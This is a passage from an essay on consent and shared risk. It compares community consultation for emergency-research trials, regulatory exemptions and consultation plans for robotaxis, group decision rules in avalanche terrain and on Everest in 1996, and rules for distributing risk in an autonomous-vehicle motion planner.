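| Stephens and colleagues, US | 17,206 | 60.6% | 21.1% | 15.2% |
| Peddle and colleagues, Canada | 1,000 | 40% | 36% | 23% |
| Bentzer and colleagues, Sweden | 2,086 | 82% | 18%, including those opposed | |
| Eussen and colleagues, Netherlands | 32 | 81% | 9% | 9% |

The questions differ too much to rank the countries, but every survey found people who did not support enrolment without consent. In the US survey, presuming consent would have been wrong for at least one person in seven. The Dutch result is encouraging because it comes from people with direct experience, but the researchers could reach only a minority of those eligible, and most respondents had already agreed to follow-up research. Seven of the 32 respondents said they had not known that they or their relative was in the trial, although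 staff were supposed to have told them.

Small changes to a question can alter the result. In the US survey, 88% of people said the study should take place in their community, 27 percentage points more than the share who wanted to take part themselves. Stephens and colleagues suggest that people may have put their own freedom ahead of the community's good, or grown more comfortable during the survey. Yet *Learning From Experience*, a review of nine studies, found more support for personal enrolment (45% to 93%) than for the exception from consent in general (35% to 84%). It also found more approval at meetings than in surveys, perhaps because meetings persuade people or because supporters are more willing to attend.

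The most common reason people gave for their concerns in the US survey was that patients should not lose the right to consent for themselves. The researchers attribute this to misunderstanding or poor wording, because the question described a patient who could not consent. But someone can understand that the patient cannot consent and still think that researchers should leave the patient out of the study.

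The result also depends on who answers. Kusterbeck, in *Ethical Challenges with EFIC Studies*, cites a 2025 paper by Keister and colleagues on whether respondents to consultation surveys resemble the target communities. Another study, *Community consultation for exception from informed consent studies*, found that respondents to market-research surveys matched the target population fairly well, except that too few were over 65.

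Even survey respondents who perfectly match the local population may not represent the patients ambulances will bring in, because those patients are not a random sample of that population. In the US injury survey, 61% of respondents were women, whereas the FDA identifies young men as being at greater risk of serious injury in car accidents.

### Opting out

The FDA encourages researchers to offer bracelets or other ways of opting out, but leaves the decision to the review board.

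Hardly anyone uses opt-outs. On the websites for the US injury trial, the landing page at a typical hospital had 2,936 views and the page on opting out had 12. Across all 52 hospitals, four people asked to opt out, although about 2,600 survey respondents had said they would not want to be enrolled.

Residents who don't wear an opt-out bracelet can't be assumed to be willing. The trial plans to enrol 8,000 patients at 120 hospitals, or about 67 at each, and a typical hospital serves 1.7 million people, so a resident's chance of being enrolled is around 1 in 26,000. Even someone firmly opposed might think that chance too small to justify wearing a bracelet for years, and most residents never saw the page that offered one.

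A high number of opt-outs is more informative than a low one. Peddle and colleagues want researchers to track how many patients withdraw and to reconsider enrolling people without consent if the number is unexpectedly high.

One person cannot opt out of the traffic on a road. A patient could use a bracelet to tell paramedics to give the usual treatment instead of an experimental one, but a robotaxi cannot leave the street each time an unwilling cyclist appears. The nearest equivalent is an opt-out for a place. A school could ask robotaxis not to stop at its gates when children are arriving, or residents could ask that empty cars not wait outside their homes. The cars would stop or wait somewhere else, quite possibly on a street whose residents are less organised. Before agreeing, the company would have to work out the risk to people on that street too.

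### What residents were asked about cars on their streets

A woman who finds test cars on her street might complain that the company has enrolled her in an experiment. Her complaint is strongest if the company does not know how its software will perform there and sends cars to find out. It is weaker if the same software has already driven millions of miles on similar streets, although the question arises again with each major update. No review board is involved, so any say she has must come from the rules on vehicles and roads.

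In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet NHTSA's safety standards. NHTSA does not normally approve a car before it goes on sale, but it investigates if a vehicle appears not to meet the standards. Many of the standards are written for a human driver who needs mirrors and a brake pedal. A manufacturer that cannot meet them can apply for a temporary exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year (Insurance Journal, 2026). According to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA signals flexible approach to AV regulation*, the application must satisfy at least one of four legal grounds, and NHTSA must also find that the exemption is in the public interest.

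Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, has used this procedure. Its vehicle has no steering wheel, brake pedal or mirrors. NHTSA investigated the company's earlier claim that the vehicle met every standard, and closed the case after exempting the vehicles for demonstration rides in August 2025. As a condition, Zoox had to cover or remove its statements that the vehicle complied. NHTSA took 60 days to grant the exemption (NHTSA, 2025).

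Zoox needed a broader exemption to charge for rides, and this time NHTSA (2026) asked the public whether to grant it and what conditions to attach. People had from 11 March to 10 April 2026 to reply. The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO (2026), a federation of transport unions, and the Consumer Technology Association (2026), an industry group that supported Zoox, were among those who wrote on the last day. Neither represents the people who walk and cycle where Zoox operates. Few people seem to have taken part. NHTSA's decision is document 134 in the official record, and nine of the earlier documents came from Zoox, so at most 124 could be published comments.

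NHTSA (2026) granted Zoox the exemption from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. It covers parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, lamps, windscreen wipers and rear visibility, on the ground that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. Zoox also needs operational authorisations from NHTSA, which the agency can widen as the technology matures. Zoox had 105 vehicles at the time and may now deploy up to 5,000. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Zoox must tell NHTSA about crashes and inappropriate stops and publish maps of where its vehicles run, and that NHTSA can withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety problems.

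The public could comment, but the proceeding mostly concerned the vehicle's equipment. According to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), NHTSA acknowledged in the decision that its authority over automated vehicles is limited. NHTSA has only begun to develop standards for how such vehicles must perform. A cyclist who asked that the vehicles leave cyclists a wider gap could have hoped for a special condition, but she had no federal standard to cite.

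Residents may have another chance at the state or local level. Quartz (2026) reports that Zoox still needed permits from two California agencies before it could charge for driverless rides there.

Tesla did not apply for an exemption for its Cybercab, which also lacks a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, because it certified that the vehicle met every applicable standard. NHTSA therefore did not ask for comments. Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026 with a small number of cars. The same day, the agency opened an investigation covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the investigation is meant to examine the data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards did not apply. The investigation is not a finding that the car breaks the rules.

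Tesla has told the public little so far. According to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026), the company answered NHTSA's 21 questions in November, but the version released to the public contained no information.

People near a Zoox had 30 days to comment to the federal government, while people near a Cybercab had no comment period. The legal route each company chose caused this difference, not how much risk its cars posed to people outside them.

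The exemption procedure may also become less open. On the day the Zoox exemption took effect, NHTSA published a rule widening the use of exemptions, under a procedure that let it act before receiving comments. It later gave people another 30 days to comment, at the request of a carmakers' association.

### A plan for a robotaxi launch

A company that wanted to do better could adapt the consultation plans that hospitals use. *An Approach to Reviewing Local Context for Exception from Informed Consent Trials* (Johnson, Rigtrup and colleagues, 2021) outlines such plans. A company preparing to launch 200 robotaxis in a new city, for example, could begin as the FDA suggests researchers do, by looking up the last 100 people injured by vehicles on its planned routes and noting their age, how they were travelling and the time of day. It would then add people those records miss, such as fire crews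 and blind pedestrians.

The company should ask the community about choices it has not yet made, and write down beforehand which answers would lead it to choose differently.

| Whom to ask | How | What to ask | Result that changes the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclists on the routes | 400 short interviews at junctions and cycle racks | May cars cross the cycle lane to drop passengers at the kerb? | If over 25% object, cars use marked bays only |
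| Fire and ambulance crews | Two paid panels of ten | Where would a stopped car block you? | Cars do not stop on any street the crews name |
| Older, blind and disabled pedestrians | Three paid panels, with a car present | Can you tell when the car is waiting for you? | If any panel cannot, the company changes the signal and tests it again |
| People living near waiting areas | Visits to 200 homes | Where and at what hours may empty cars wait? | If over 25% object, the company looks for another site and consults there |

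With each question, the company should tell the person answering what risks both options pose to them. For example, it should tell a cyclist how many collisions it expects per year if cars cross the cycle lane and how many if they use marked bays. It should also tell her how both numbers compare with those for human taxi drivers, and that nobody will ask for her consent before a car passes her. Prospective passengers can give or refuse consent to their own risk in the app, so the company should not pool their answers with hers.

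The 25% limit is a judgement, and another company might defend 10% or 40%. Fixing it in advance stops the company from deciding after seeing the result that 30% is acceptable. The sample also has to be large enough to give a reliable estimate of how many people object. If a quarter of 400 randomly chosen cyclists object, the true share is probably within about four percentage points of that. With 50 cyclists, the margin would be about 12 points.

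Cost is a weak excuse for not consulting the community. At the sedative trial's $18,822 per site, consulting in all 14 of Waymo's cities would have cost about $264,000, or 17 cents for each driverless ride the company completed in California in September 2026. The real cost would be higher, because hospitals can find the people they need to consult in their waiting rooms, while a robotaxi company would have to search for them.

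Delay is a more serious objection. Consultation for the sedative trial took nine months at the last five hospitals. In that time, a fleet might have replaced 5 million miles of human driving. If it performed as well as Waymo's cars have elsewhere, the wait would mean about three more crashes that injured a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. The company can avoid most of this delay by consulting while it maps the city and prepares its depots. It would still have to speak to people before its first road test, because that test also exposes them to risk.

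### How the plan can fail

Most of the people who answer may not be the ones at risk. Suppose the company replaces its interviews at cycle racks with an online survey of the whole city, and 1,000 people reply, of whom 50 cycle. If 90% of the others and 20% of the cyclists accept cars crossing the cycle lane, the company can truthfully announce 86.5% approval, although 80% of the cyclists, who bear the risk, object. Reporting each group separately would reveal this, but not the views of people who have given up cycling there because the traffic frightens them, so the company would need to look for them as well.

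Holding meetings does not fix low turnout. Each hospital in the US injury trial held at least four online meetings, but total attendance across a typical hospital's meetings was 38.

The questions may also encourage approval. Nearly everyone will say yes if asked whether they want safer streets, just as 87.7% of people in the US injury survey said that emergency research was necessary. Combining answers can also inflate support. In that survey, counting "I do not know" as "yes" would have raised support for being enrolled from 60.6% to 81.7%. The company can guard against these problems by having someone independent write the questions, putting them in random order and publishing every answer separately.

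A two-minute interview also gives people little time to think about small probabilities. *Public Deliberation as a Novel Method* tested a slower approach, in which people learn about the choices before discussing them. This should produce better-informed answers, but if the company writes the lessons, it can still steer the discussion.

Finally, residents' answers may be unable to change anything. By the time residents meet the company, it may have leased its depots, announced a launch date and finished the software. Medical consultation guards against this because a review board can refuse the study. But all 52 hospitals in the US injury trial received approval. The boards may have been right, since the rule sets no minimum level of support, but the approvals don't show how much opposition would have led any board to refuse.

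The sedative trial went beyond the rule by giving six patient representatives full votes on the committee that ran it. A robotaxi company could give cyclists and fire crews votes on a committee that can postpone the launch. It could also publish each concern they raise, with the change it made in response or its reason for making none. If no answer could change its plans, the company should publish the plans as public disclosure rather than ask residents to spend time on a consultation.

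## How expeditions decide on shared risk

One skier can often stop the whole party, a power that a cyclist doesn't get by answering a robotaxi company's survey. Mountaineers and skiers have rules for using that power, which avalanche instructors teach. The rules are most useful as a model for passengers in the same car because they, like skiers, have chosen to make the trip.

*What we together risk* (2021) describes two hikers on Sgùrr na Banachdich, a mountain on the Isle of Skye. One wanted to go down, but Alex wanted to carry on up, being less averse to risk. They talked it over in the rain and turned back. An hour later, when they would have been returning from the summit, a thunderstorm hit. If they had roped themselves together in the mist with Alex in front, Alex would have had to choose for both.

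Skiers depend on one another even without a rope. *Decision Making in Avalanche Terrain*, a student handbook from a US avalanche-training organisation, reports that about 53% of people completely buried by an avalanche die (Zacharias, 2019). The chance of survival drops significantly after ten minutes, so outside help usually comes too late. To reach someone under three feet of snow, companions have to move more than a tonne of it. A skier who dislikes the plan halfway up can't simply go home, because she would have no one to dig her out and the group would have one fewer rescuer.

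### The rules as taught

Zacharias has the members of a group compare their goals, fitness and tolerance for risk before they leave. They read the avalanche forecast, choose a route and "close" some slopes, which means agreeing not to ski them that day however good they look from the top. This protects people from talking themselves into a descent when they stand above untouched snow in sunshine. As a result, the group will sometimes miss a slope that was safe. Comparing goals early also lets people who want different things find out while they can still make other plans. If conditions surprise the group, they are supposed to switch to easier terrain.

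Doug Stenclik, a ski-shop owner writing for the website WildSnow, advises skiers to choose partners who accept similar levels of risk, but two strangers in a shared taxi can't choose each other that way.

The best-known rule is the veto. Any member, however inexperienced, can refuse a slope, and the whole group then turns back or takes another route. The others may try to change her mind, but they can't overrule her. The veto protects the least willing member from a risk she hasn't accepted, and it makes the group act on a danger that only she has noticed. But it also lets the most cautious person set the limit for everyone, and the others may lose a day's skiing because she was mistaken.

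A group might judge the snow better by majority vote. Ebert and Morreau (2022) calculate in *Safety in numbers* that if three skiers each have an 80% chance of judging a slope correctly and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. But if misleading evidence makes each skier more likely to be wrong than right, the majority is even more likely to be wrong than a single skier.

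Ebert and Morreau also distinguish how likely the slope is to avalanche from whether that risk is worth taking, two questions that skiers tend to treat as one. Two skiers may know more than the third about the likelihood of an avalanche, but that doesn't entitle them to decide for her whether the risk is worth taking. Ebert and Morreau conclude that when the stakes are high, it may be wrong to commit someone to a descent just because most of the group think it safe enough. A group could pool its estimates of the danger and then let each member refuse.

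A turnaround time commits the party to start back by a fixed hour, wherever it is. Zacharias suggests keeping an hour of daylight in reserve. The rule leaves time for the descent, which is easy to neglect on the way up. *Mountaineers on Mount Everest* reports that 66 people in the study's main group, all first-time climbers, died between 1990 and 2019, 36 of them on their way down from the summit.

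Under a fixed turnaround time, a climber 20 minutes below the summit in good weather has to turn back, although she would probably have been fine. A more flexible rule would let her use her judgement, but she would be deciding when she was exhausted, short of oxygen and badly wanted to continue.

Finally, a party can give a guide authority to decide for everyone. This is quick, and it helps beginners who cannot assess snow. But if everyone follows the guide, the group's judgement is no better than the guide's. The group may also have less evidence to go on, because, as Ebert and Morreau point out, people who leave the decision to an expert may stop looking for evidence themselves. A guide also has a business to run, and it depends on clients reaching summits.

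### How groups behave

Researchers have mostly studied these groups by asking skiers to recall their trips. In *Group Dynamics and Decision Making*, Bright (2010) surveyed 524 people about one outing they took with at least one companion in avalanche terrain during the 2009–10 season. About 70% described an outing in Colorado. Bright asked about communication, decision-making, leadership and other features of the group, and found that each was positively related to the others and to the outcomes of the group's decisions.

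This fits what instructors teach, but it is weak evidence that good discussion keeps people alive. Only survivors could answer, and they reported on both how the group decided and how the decision turned out, so an enjoyable day may have led them to remember the discussion as better than it was.

Guang, Ahonen and colleagues surveyed 215 skiers for *Skiing in Avalanche Terrain With or Without a Leader*, presented at the 2024 International Snow Science Workshop. They recruited the skiers from a Norwegian research panel and an avalanche course, and compared the 101 who had a formal or informal leader on their most recent group trip with the 114 who did not. All the skiers rated their trust in the group, their confidence in its decisions, and up to 19 statements about how it worked, such as whether everyone voiced their concerns.

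Trust and confidence were about the same with and without a leader, but skiers with a leader rated their groups about 6% lower overall and 14% lower on skill. This does not show that leaders make groups worse, because some of the skill questions were about whether members had similar abilities, and people may be more likely to follow a leader when their abilities differ.

Guang and colleagues then looked at which answers tended to go together. Among skiers with a leader, the main clusters were about openness to objections, skill at assessing avalanches, and involvement in decisions. Among skiers without a leader, the main clusters were about preparedness and harmony. The researchers interpret the clusters as the standards by which skiers judge their groups, and they worry that people who rely on harmony will go along with a bad plan. That is plausible, but answers can cluster for other reasons,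 and the survey did not measure safety.

Langford (2023) interviewed nine people in depth for *How do recreationists manage avalanche risk when travelling in the winter backcountry?* and mapped the steps in the decisions they described. Some decisions were direct responses to one or two cues, while others involved one or more stages of assessment before the person acted. Relationships, communication and physical wellbeing influenced the decisions, as did information about the snow.

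Nine interviews are too few to show how common each pattern is. But the direct responses suggest a practical problem for the veto, because a companion can't object in time if someone has already acted. Groups need planned stops where everyone catches up and talks before the next exposed slope, as Zacharias recommends.

### Silence and deference

A veto protects only people who use it. Zacharias writes that accident victims often remember wanting to object but keeping quiet because of social pressure or a lack of confidence. In the Norwegian survey, only ten of the 215 skiers said they had either kept an opinion to themselves or had none and followed the group. The true share may well be higher, since the respondents were volunteers with an interest in avalanche safety, and people may be reluctant to admit going along with something they doubted.

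If four skiers are all uneasy about a slope, but each hides it and thinks the other three are happy to go, they may ski it even though none of them wants to. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

Groups also lose information when some members stay silent. Dassler, Fjellaksel and Morreau (2024), in *Collective Intelligence in Safety Judgements by Groups of Skiers*, asked students on avalanche courses to estimate the steepness of 13 slopes by eye and then measure it. The researchers simulated groups by averaging randomly drawn estimates. The average of four estimates was about as accurate as one person's measurement. This was a small pilot study on slopes of less than 30 degrees, and the members of the simulated groups never had to talk to each other. In a real group of four, two confident people might do all the talking, and the other two estimates would be lost.

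Skiers also defer to companions who seem like experts, a tendency known as the expert halo. Ebert and Morreau note that the impression may rest on age or a record of avoiding avalanches, neither of which is necessarily a good sign of expertise. Someone who skis 50 slopes, each with a 1% chance of an avalanche, has a 61% chance of setting off none, so a reckless skier can look like an expert. Zacharias makes the same point about learning from experience, because a group that gets home safely may have decided well or been lucky.

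Ebert and Morreau suggest that skiers share their evidence, vote before discussing what it means, and then talk and vote again. They could each hand in a red or black card, or all put a thumb up or down on the count of three. Voting before the discussion stops the first speaker from swaying everyone else. Cards, unlike thumbs, are anonymous, but in a party of two, anyone who voted yes can still tell if the other person voted no. The proposal comes from voting theory and research on juries, and Ebert and Morreau acknowledge that nobody has validated it for groups in avalanche terrain.

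Stenclik has a simpler suggestion, which is to ask "Should we ski it?" instead of announcing that the slope looks good.

### Everest, 10 May 1996

Rob Hall, a New Zealand guide who had led clients up Everest for years, told those on his 1996 expedition that his decision to turn back would be final. Advnture's *What was the 1996 Everest disaster?* gives the agreed turnaround time as 2 p.m., though some accounts say 1 p.m.

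According to firsthand reports in the Himalayan Database's *Everest* entry for the expedition, the party left its highest camp at 11:30 p.m. on 9 May. About two hours later, Frank Fischbeck, a client who had been on Everest three times before, turned back with a Sherpa. The weather was perfect, but he felt unwell and had a bad feeling about the climb. The others went on. Fischbeck's right to leave was weaker than a veto, but he could use it safely because the camp was still close and the Sherpa went with him.

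Higher up, the party lost an hour because nobody had fixed the ropes above the South Summit, a lower peak on the ridge. Another guided group, led by Scott Fischer, added to the congestion. Around 2 p.m., the climber Ed Viesturs, watching through a telescope from a lower camp, still saw people scattered along the high ridge.

At 2:15 p.m. Hall radioed from the summit that one of his clients, Doug Hansen, seemed to be on his way up and that he would wait for him. Accounts conflict on when Hansen arrived. According to a letter in the Himalayan Database, Hall was still waiting at 2:30, and at 4:15 he was calling for oxygen from the top of the Hillary Step, a steep section just below the summit. By then Hansen was very weak, and nobody could persuade Hall to leave him. Night fell and a storm blew in. Hansen and Hall died, as did Andy Harris, another of the expedition's guides, and Yasuko Namba,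 a client. The American Alpine Club's *Rob Hall, 1961-1996* (1997) reports eight deaths on the mountain during the storm.

The turnaround time failed because the person who set it could also waive it. The clients had agreed to obey Hall, and nobody on the summit had authority over him. Hall had understandable reasons to wait, since bad weather had defeated his expedition the year before and Hansen was close to the summit. Such pressures are predictable on an expedition where a place can cost $65,000 to $125,000, according to Dave Roos. Under a stricter arrangement, someone at base camp who wasn't trying to reach the summit could have ordered everyone down at 2 p.m. Hall could still have ignored the order, but only by defying that person.

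Waiting for Hansen does not explain all the deaths. Namba was already on the summit at 2:15, and she also died. Jon Krakauer, a journalist on the expedition, stayed at the summit for only a few minutes and still reached camp in violent wind with his oxygen gone. The delay over the ropes had used up much of the safety margin that the turnaround time was meant to protect.

The danger also spread to people who had not chosen to stay out late. Beck Weathers, a client who did not reach the summit, was waiting for the others to come down. He was out in the open for almost 20 hours and barely survived. The next day, two Sherpas climbed towards Hall with oxygen and a hot drink. Wind and cold made them fear for their own lives, and they had to turn back about 200 metres below him. A party that agrees to take a risk may also endanger the people who try to rescue it.

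Descending from the summit has since become safer. In the main group studied in *Mountaineers on Mount Everest*, 6.1% of those who reached the top in 1995–99 died on the way down, compared with 0.9% in 2015–19. Stricter turnaround times may have helped, but so may better forecasts, ropes and oxygen supplies. Deaths fell only from nine to seven, because more than five times as many people reached the summit. These figures suggest that the industry has partly made climbing safer and partly built the infrastructure for more people to face the same risks, the two possibilities raised in ExplorersWeb's *The 1996 Everest Tragedy, 30 Years Later*.

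### Two passengers in one car

Suppose Ana and Ben share a robotaxi in heavy rain, and Ana wants to stop at a car park 100 metres ahead. In this invented example, each passenger's risk over a million such trips is 10 if the car drives on and 1 if it waits, on the same 0-to-100 severity scale as before. A veto works well here because Ana avoids a risk she doesn't want and Ben loses only 20 minutes. If Ben were on his way to hospital, the delay would matter much more, and he would have a serious objection to stopping.

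Now suppose the car enters thick fog on a motorway, with Ben in the front and Ana in the back. If the car keeps its speed, it is more likely to hit something ahead, which would hurt Ben more. If it slows down, another vehicle is more likely to hit it from behind, which would hurt Ana more.

| Action | Ana's risk | Ben's risk | Risk to the driver behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same speed | 20 | 50 | 10 |
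| Slow down | 45 | 20 | 30 |
| Stop on the hard shoulder | 60 | 60 | 25 |

Ben vetoes keeping the same speed, Ana vetoes slowing down, and both veto stopping. The driver behind has no say. The vetoes rule out every option, but the car has to do something. If the software treats any veto as an order to stop, it will choose the worst option for both passengers. If it obeys only the first person to object, Ana can speak first and cut her own risk by 25 while adding 30 to Ben's.

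The veto works on a mountain because the party can usually choose a safer option, such as going home the way it came. It fails when the party has no safer option. A skier who objects halfway across a suspect slope may have to cross the same snow to get back, and a slope that was firm in the morning may be unstable once the sun has warmed it.

A car's designers can borrow the mountaineers' remedy and have the car ask its passengers earlier. The car could tell Ana and Ben about the fog before the last exit and leave the motorway if either of them objects. It could also ask each of them before the trip whether they accept driving in fog, and follow the stricter answer without revealing whose it was, although two passengers could easily guess. Past the last exit, the car would follow a plan they had already seen. Either of them could still end the ride with a pullover button like Waymo's, but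 the car would treat it as a request to stop at the next safe place.

The company could also set the equivalent of a turnaround time, such as a rule that the car takes the next exit when visibility falls below a set distance. Experience on Everest suggests that neither a passenger who is late for a flight nor a manager who wants the car to finish its trip should be able to switch this rule off.

### People below the slope

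An avalanche begins in a start zone, usually a slope of 30 to 45 degrees, gathers snow and speed along a track, and slows in a run-out zone. A footpath or a road may cross the run-out zone, so skiers can release an avalanche onto people they have never met.

Suppose four skiers could each veto a slope, but all agree to ski it. There is a 1-in-500 chance that one of them sets off an avalanche. They go one at a time, so it would catch only one skier, who would have a one-in-four chance of dying. Each skier's risk of death is therefore 1 in 8,000. Six snowshoers are resting on a path below. Half of such avalanches would reach the path and completely bury three of the snowshoers. If 53% of the buried people die, as in Zacharias's figures, each snowshoer's risk of death is about 1 in 3,800.

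Each snowshoer is therefore about twice as likely to die as each skier, and gets nothing in return. The skiers' main precaution is to go one at a time. If all four were on the slope together, with the same chance of an avalanche, each would face a 1-in-2,000 risk. Going one at a time cuts that risk by three quarters but doesn't change the snowshoers' risk.

The skiers could reply that anyone who walks below a steep, snowy slope accepts the danger of avalanches. As with tacit consent on the road, this may be true of an experienced snowshoer who has read the forecast and chosen to stop there, but not of a family driving below. Skiers who regularly pass above and below one another might also consider the danger a fair exchange, in Hansson's sense, but the family isn't part of that exchange because it never skis above anyone.

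Giving the snowshoers a veto would be impractical, since they may be out of earshot and may not know they need one. But the skiers can act as though someone below had refused, by waiting a quarter of an hour until the path is clear or picking a slope with nothing underneath it. If trees or mist hide the path, they should assume someone is there, just as a car's software can assume a pedestrian is behind a parked van.

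Passengers can also agree unanimously to put someone else at risk. If Ana and Ben both want their car to move 20 centimetres towards a cyclist, neither imposes anything on the other, and a veto they share won't prevent the move. The cyclist needs a limit that the passengers cannot waive, even unanimously.

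## Rules for combining several people's risks and preferences

A limit that passengers cannot waive would rule out the worst options for the cyclist, but the car would still have to choose among the rest. To do that, it needs a rule that turns several people's risks into one decision.

In an example with invented numbers, a robotaxi catches up with a cyclist on a two-lane road with an oncoming car. Its software can find only three manoeuvres: (A) squeeze past within its own lane, (B) cross the centre line at full speed, or (C) slow down and then cross the line. The table gives each person's risk over a million such manoeuvres, on the same 0-to-100 severity scale as before.

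| Option | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Total | Largest risk | Average gap between two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 12 | 2 | 16 | 12 | 6.7 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 5 | 18 | 7 | 1.3 |

A has the lowest total risk and also the lowest risk for the passenger. An observer therefore couldn't tell a car programmed to protect only its passenger from one programmed to minimise everyone's total risk, because both would take A. A rule of equal shares leads to B, and a rule that minimises the largest individual risk leads to C.

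A prevents the most harm, saving the equivalent of one death in every 50 million manoeuvres compared with C. But under A the cyclist bears three quarters of the risk and gets nothing from the trip. Switching to C would halve her risk but add 5 to the passenger's and 3 to the oncoming driver's.

B gives everyone the same risk, but it is hard to defend because everyone, including the cyclist, would be safer under C. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, that a rule that values only equality will make people worse off even when nobody gains. A designer could first discard any option that is worse for everyone than some other option, then choose the most equal one left, which would be C rather than A. But this fix is narrow. An option with a risk of 6.9 for each person would survive because the passenger's risk would be 0.1 points lower than under C. The designer would then have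 to choose it over C, although the other two people's risks would rise by a total of 2.8 points.

Rule C protects whoever is worst off, but it ignores everyone else. It would choose a risk of 7 for each of three people over a risk of 8 for one and 1 for each of the other two, which more than doubles the total risk to reduce one person's risk by one point.

Voting would not help the cyclist. If all three people voted for their own safest option, A would win by two votes to one.

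A risk ceiling of 10 would help her, because it rules out A. Of the two remaining options, C has the lower total risk, so a designer who minimises total risk under this ceiling would choose C. The number is hard to choose, since a ceiling of 13 would change nothing and a ceiling of 6 would rule out every option.

Vetoes let each person set a separate limit. Suppose the passenger and the driver each refuse any risk above 8, and the cyclist refuses any above 6. Only C respects all three limits. But if the driver's limit is 4, C is ruled out too and no option remains, as with Ana and Ben in the fog. Even staying behind the cyclist would put some risk on her and on the people in the vehicles behind. Engineers call a machine's inability to move when it accepts no risk the "freezing robot problem".

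### A planner that combines the rules

Geisslinger and colleagues built their open-source planner on the view that no single rule is enough. At each time step, the software generates possible paths by combining different sideways movements with different changes of speed, and estimates each road user's risk on each path as described earlier. It then sorts the paths into four levels of validity, using checks that include whether the car can physically follow the path, whether it would hit something, and whether the risk would exceed a ceiling the researchers call the maximum acceptable risk. It keeps only the paths in the highest level available, assigns each a penalty, follows the path with the lowest penalty for one step, and repeats the process.

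The software scores valid paths on a combination of risk, progress and comfort, but if there are none, it considers risk alone. It can therefore trade a cyclist's safety against a passenger's punctuality as long as the risk stays below the ceiling. It could even choose B over C if it weighted the time saved by not slowing down more heavily than the extra risk to all three people.

Geisslinger's later dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), illustrates the ceiling's purpose. An automated car follows a slow scooter on a country road, with lorries coming the other way. Without a ceiling, overtaking has the lower cost, because the scooter is keeping the car well below its target speed. A strict enough ceiling should keep the car behind the scooter however long the delay.

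However, a lower ceiling can increase someone's risk, because the planner allows every path when they all exceed the ceiling. In the overtaking example, lowering the ceiling from 10 to 6 would make path A available again. Software that minimised total risk would then choose A, doubling the cyclist's risk. A designer could avoid this by having the car take the path that exceeds the ceiling by the least, which is C.

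Neither the paper nor the dissertation settles how high the ceiling should be. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that governments already set such limits implicitly, through speed limits and rules on safe distances. They suggest the risk from today's human drivers as a first indication of where to set the ceiling, but expect the public to demand something considerably safer. A ceiling on each manoeuvre also doesn't stop small risks from adding up.

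### The cost of a path

The planner calculates the risk part of the cost as follows:

J_risk = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − (w_B / n) × J_R

J_B is the average risk of the n road users. When n is fixed, minimising this average also minimises the total. J_E is the average gap between two road users' risks, J_M represents the worst harm anyone could suffer, and J_R is a discount for people responsible for the risk. The weights, w, set how much each principle counts.

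The preprint of the original paper misprints the last term as w_B × J_B, which would cancel the first term and remove total risk from the calculation. The surrounding text makes clear that the last term should be the responsibility term, and the dissertation has the corrected version.

The first three terms can be applied to the overtaking example if the largest risk stands in for the worst harm. With a weight of one third each, A scores 8.0, B scores 5.3 and C scores 4.8, so the car chooses C, which has the lowest score. It chooses A only if total risk gets more than about 89% of the weight and the other two principles share the rest. If equality and total risk share all the weight, B has the lowest score once equality gets more than 60%. A weighted sum makes levelling down less likely but doesn't rule it out.

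The planner's real third term leaves out probability. It takes the greatest harm anyone could suffer on a path and raises it to a power, γ, that brings it into the same range as the much smaller risks. Suppose the worst collision in A is a knock from the robotaxi's mirror, with a severity of 40, and the worst in C is a head-on crash, with a severity of 90. The term then favours A, although A exposes the cyclist to the largest risk in the table.

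Geisslinger and colleagues trace this principle to the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued for giving priority to the people who are worst off. They want to consider the severity of harm separately from its probability because a likely bruise and an unlikely death can have the same risk score. Road planners make a related distinction when they replace junctions with roundabouts, which Krügel notes have more crashes overall but fewer serious ones. This is a good reason to give severity extra weight, but not to ignore probability, because planners build roundabouts to make serious crashes less probable. Geisslinger's dissertation includes a case where ignoring probability looks plainly wrong. Following the principle means choosing certain injuries of 0.6 and 0.5 to two people, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible injury, over a 50% chance of the worst injury for each. The certain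 injuries carry more total risk and distribute it less equally.

### A discount for responsibility

The last term gives a person's risk less weight if that person is responsible for it. Each road user gets a value, r, from 0 (no responsibility) up to but not including 1. A value of 0.5 halves the weight of that person's risk in the average.

Responsibility can arise in three ways. The first is breaking a traffic rule. The software maps the area that each road user could reach while obeying physics and the law. If a collision would happen outside a cyclist's area, for example, it treats the cyclist as responsible. The second is driving a motor vehicle. Drivers get a small responsibility value r however well they drive, because motor vehicles create most of the danger on the road. The third is having the better chance to avoid a collision, as the driver behind usually does in a rear-end crash.

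The discount can work for or against the cyclist. Suppose total risk has 80% of the weight in the overtaking example, and equality and the largest risk have 10% each. C scores 5.6 and A scores 6.1, so the car chooses C, which has the lower score. If the cyclist has broken a rule and her r is 0.5, the scores become 4.8 for C and 4.5 for A, and the car squeezes past her. The discount on motor vehicles can favour her instead. If she has done nothing wrong, and the passenger and the oncoming driver each have an r above 0.25, even a car that minimises total risk will choose C.

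The preprint subtracts the whole discount without dividing it by n, the number of road users. With three road users, the cyclist's risk adds only a third of its value to the average, so an r of 0.5 would subtract more than her risk had added. The software would then score a path as better because it endangered her. Geisslinger recognised this problem and divides the discount by n in the formula, so that her risk always counts against a path.

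One argument for the discount is that it's fair, much as Kauppinen argues about people who recklessly create danger. Another is that it discourages pedestrians who know that automated cars will stop from stepping in front of them. The second argument is weak, because a discount can deter only people who know about it, and pedestrians would be unlikely to learn about it by watching the cars. Geisslinger reports that even a selfish planner and an ethical one are hard to tell apart in any single scenario.

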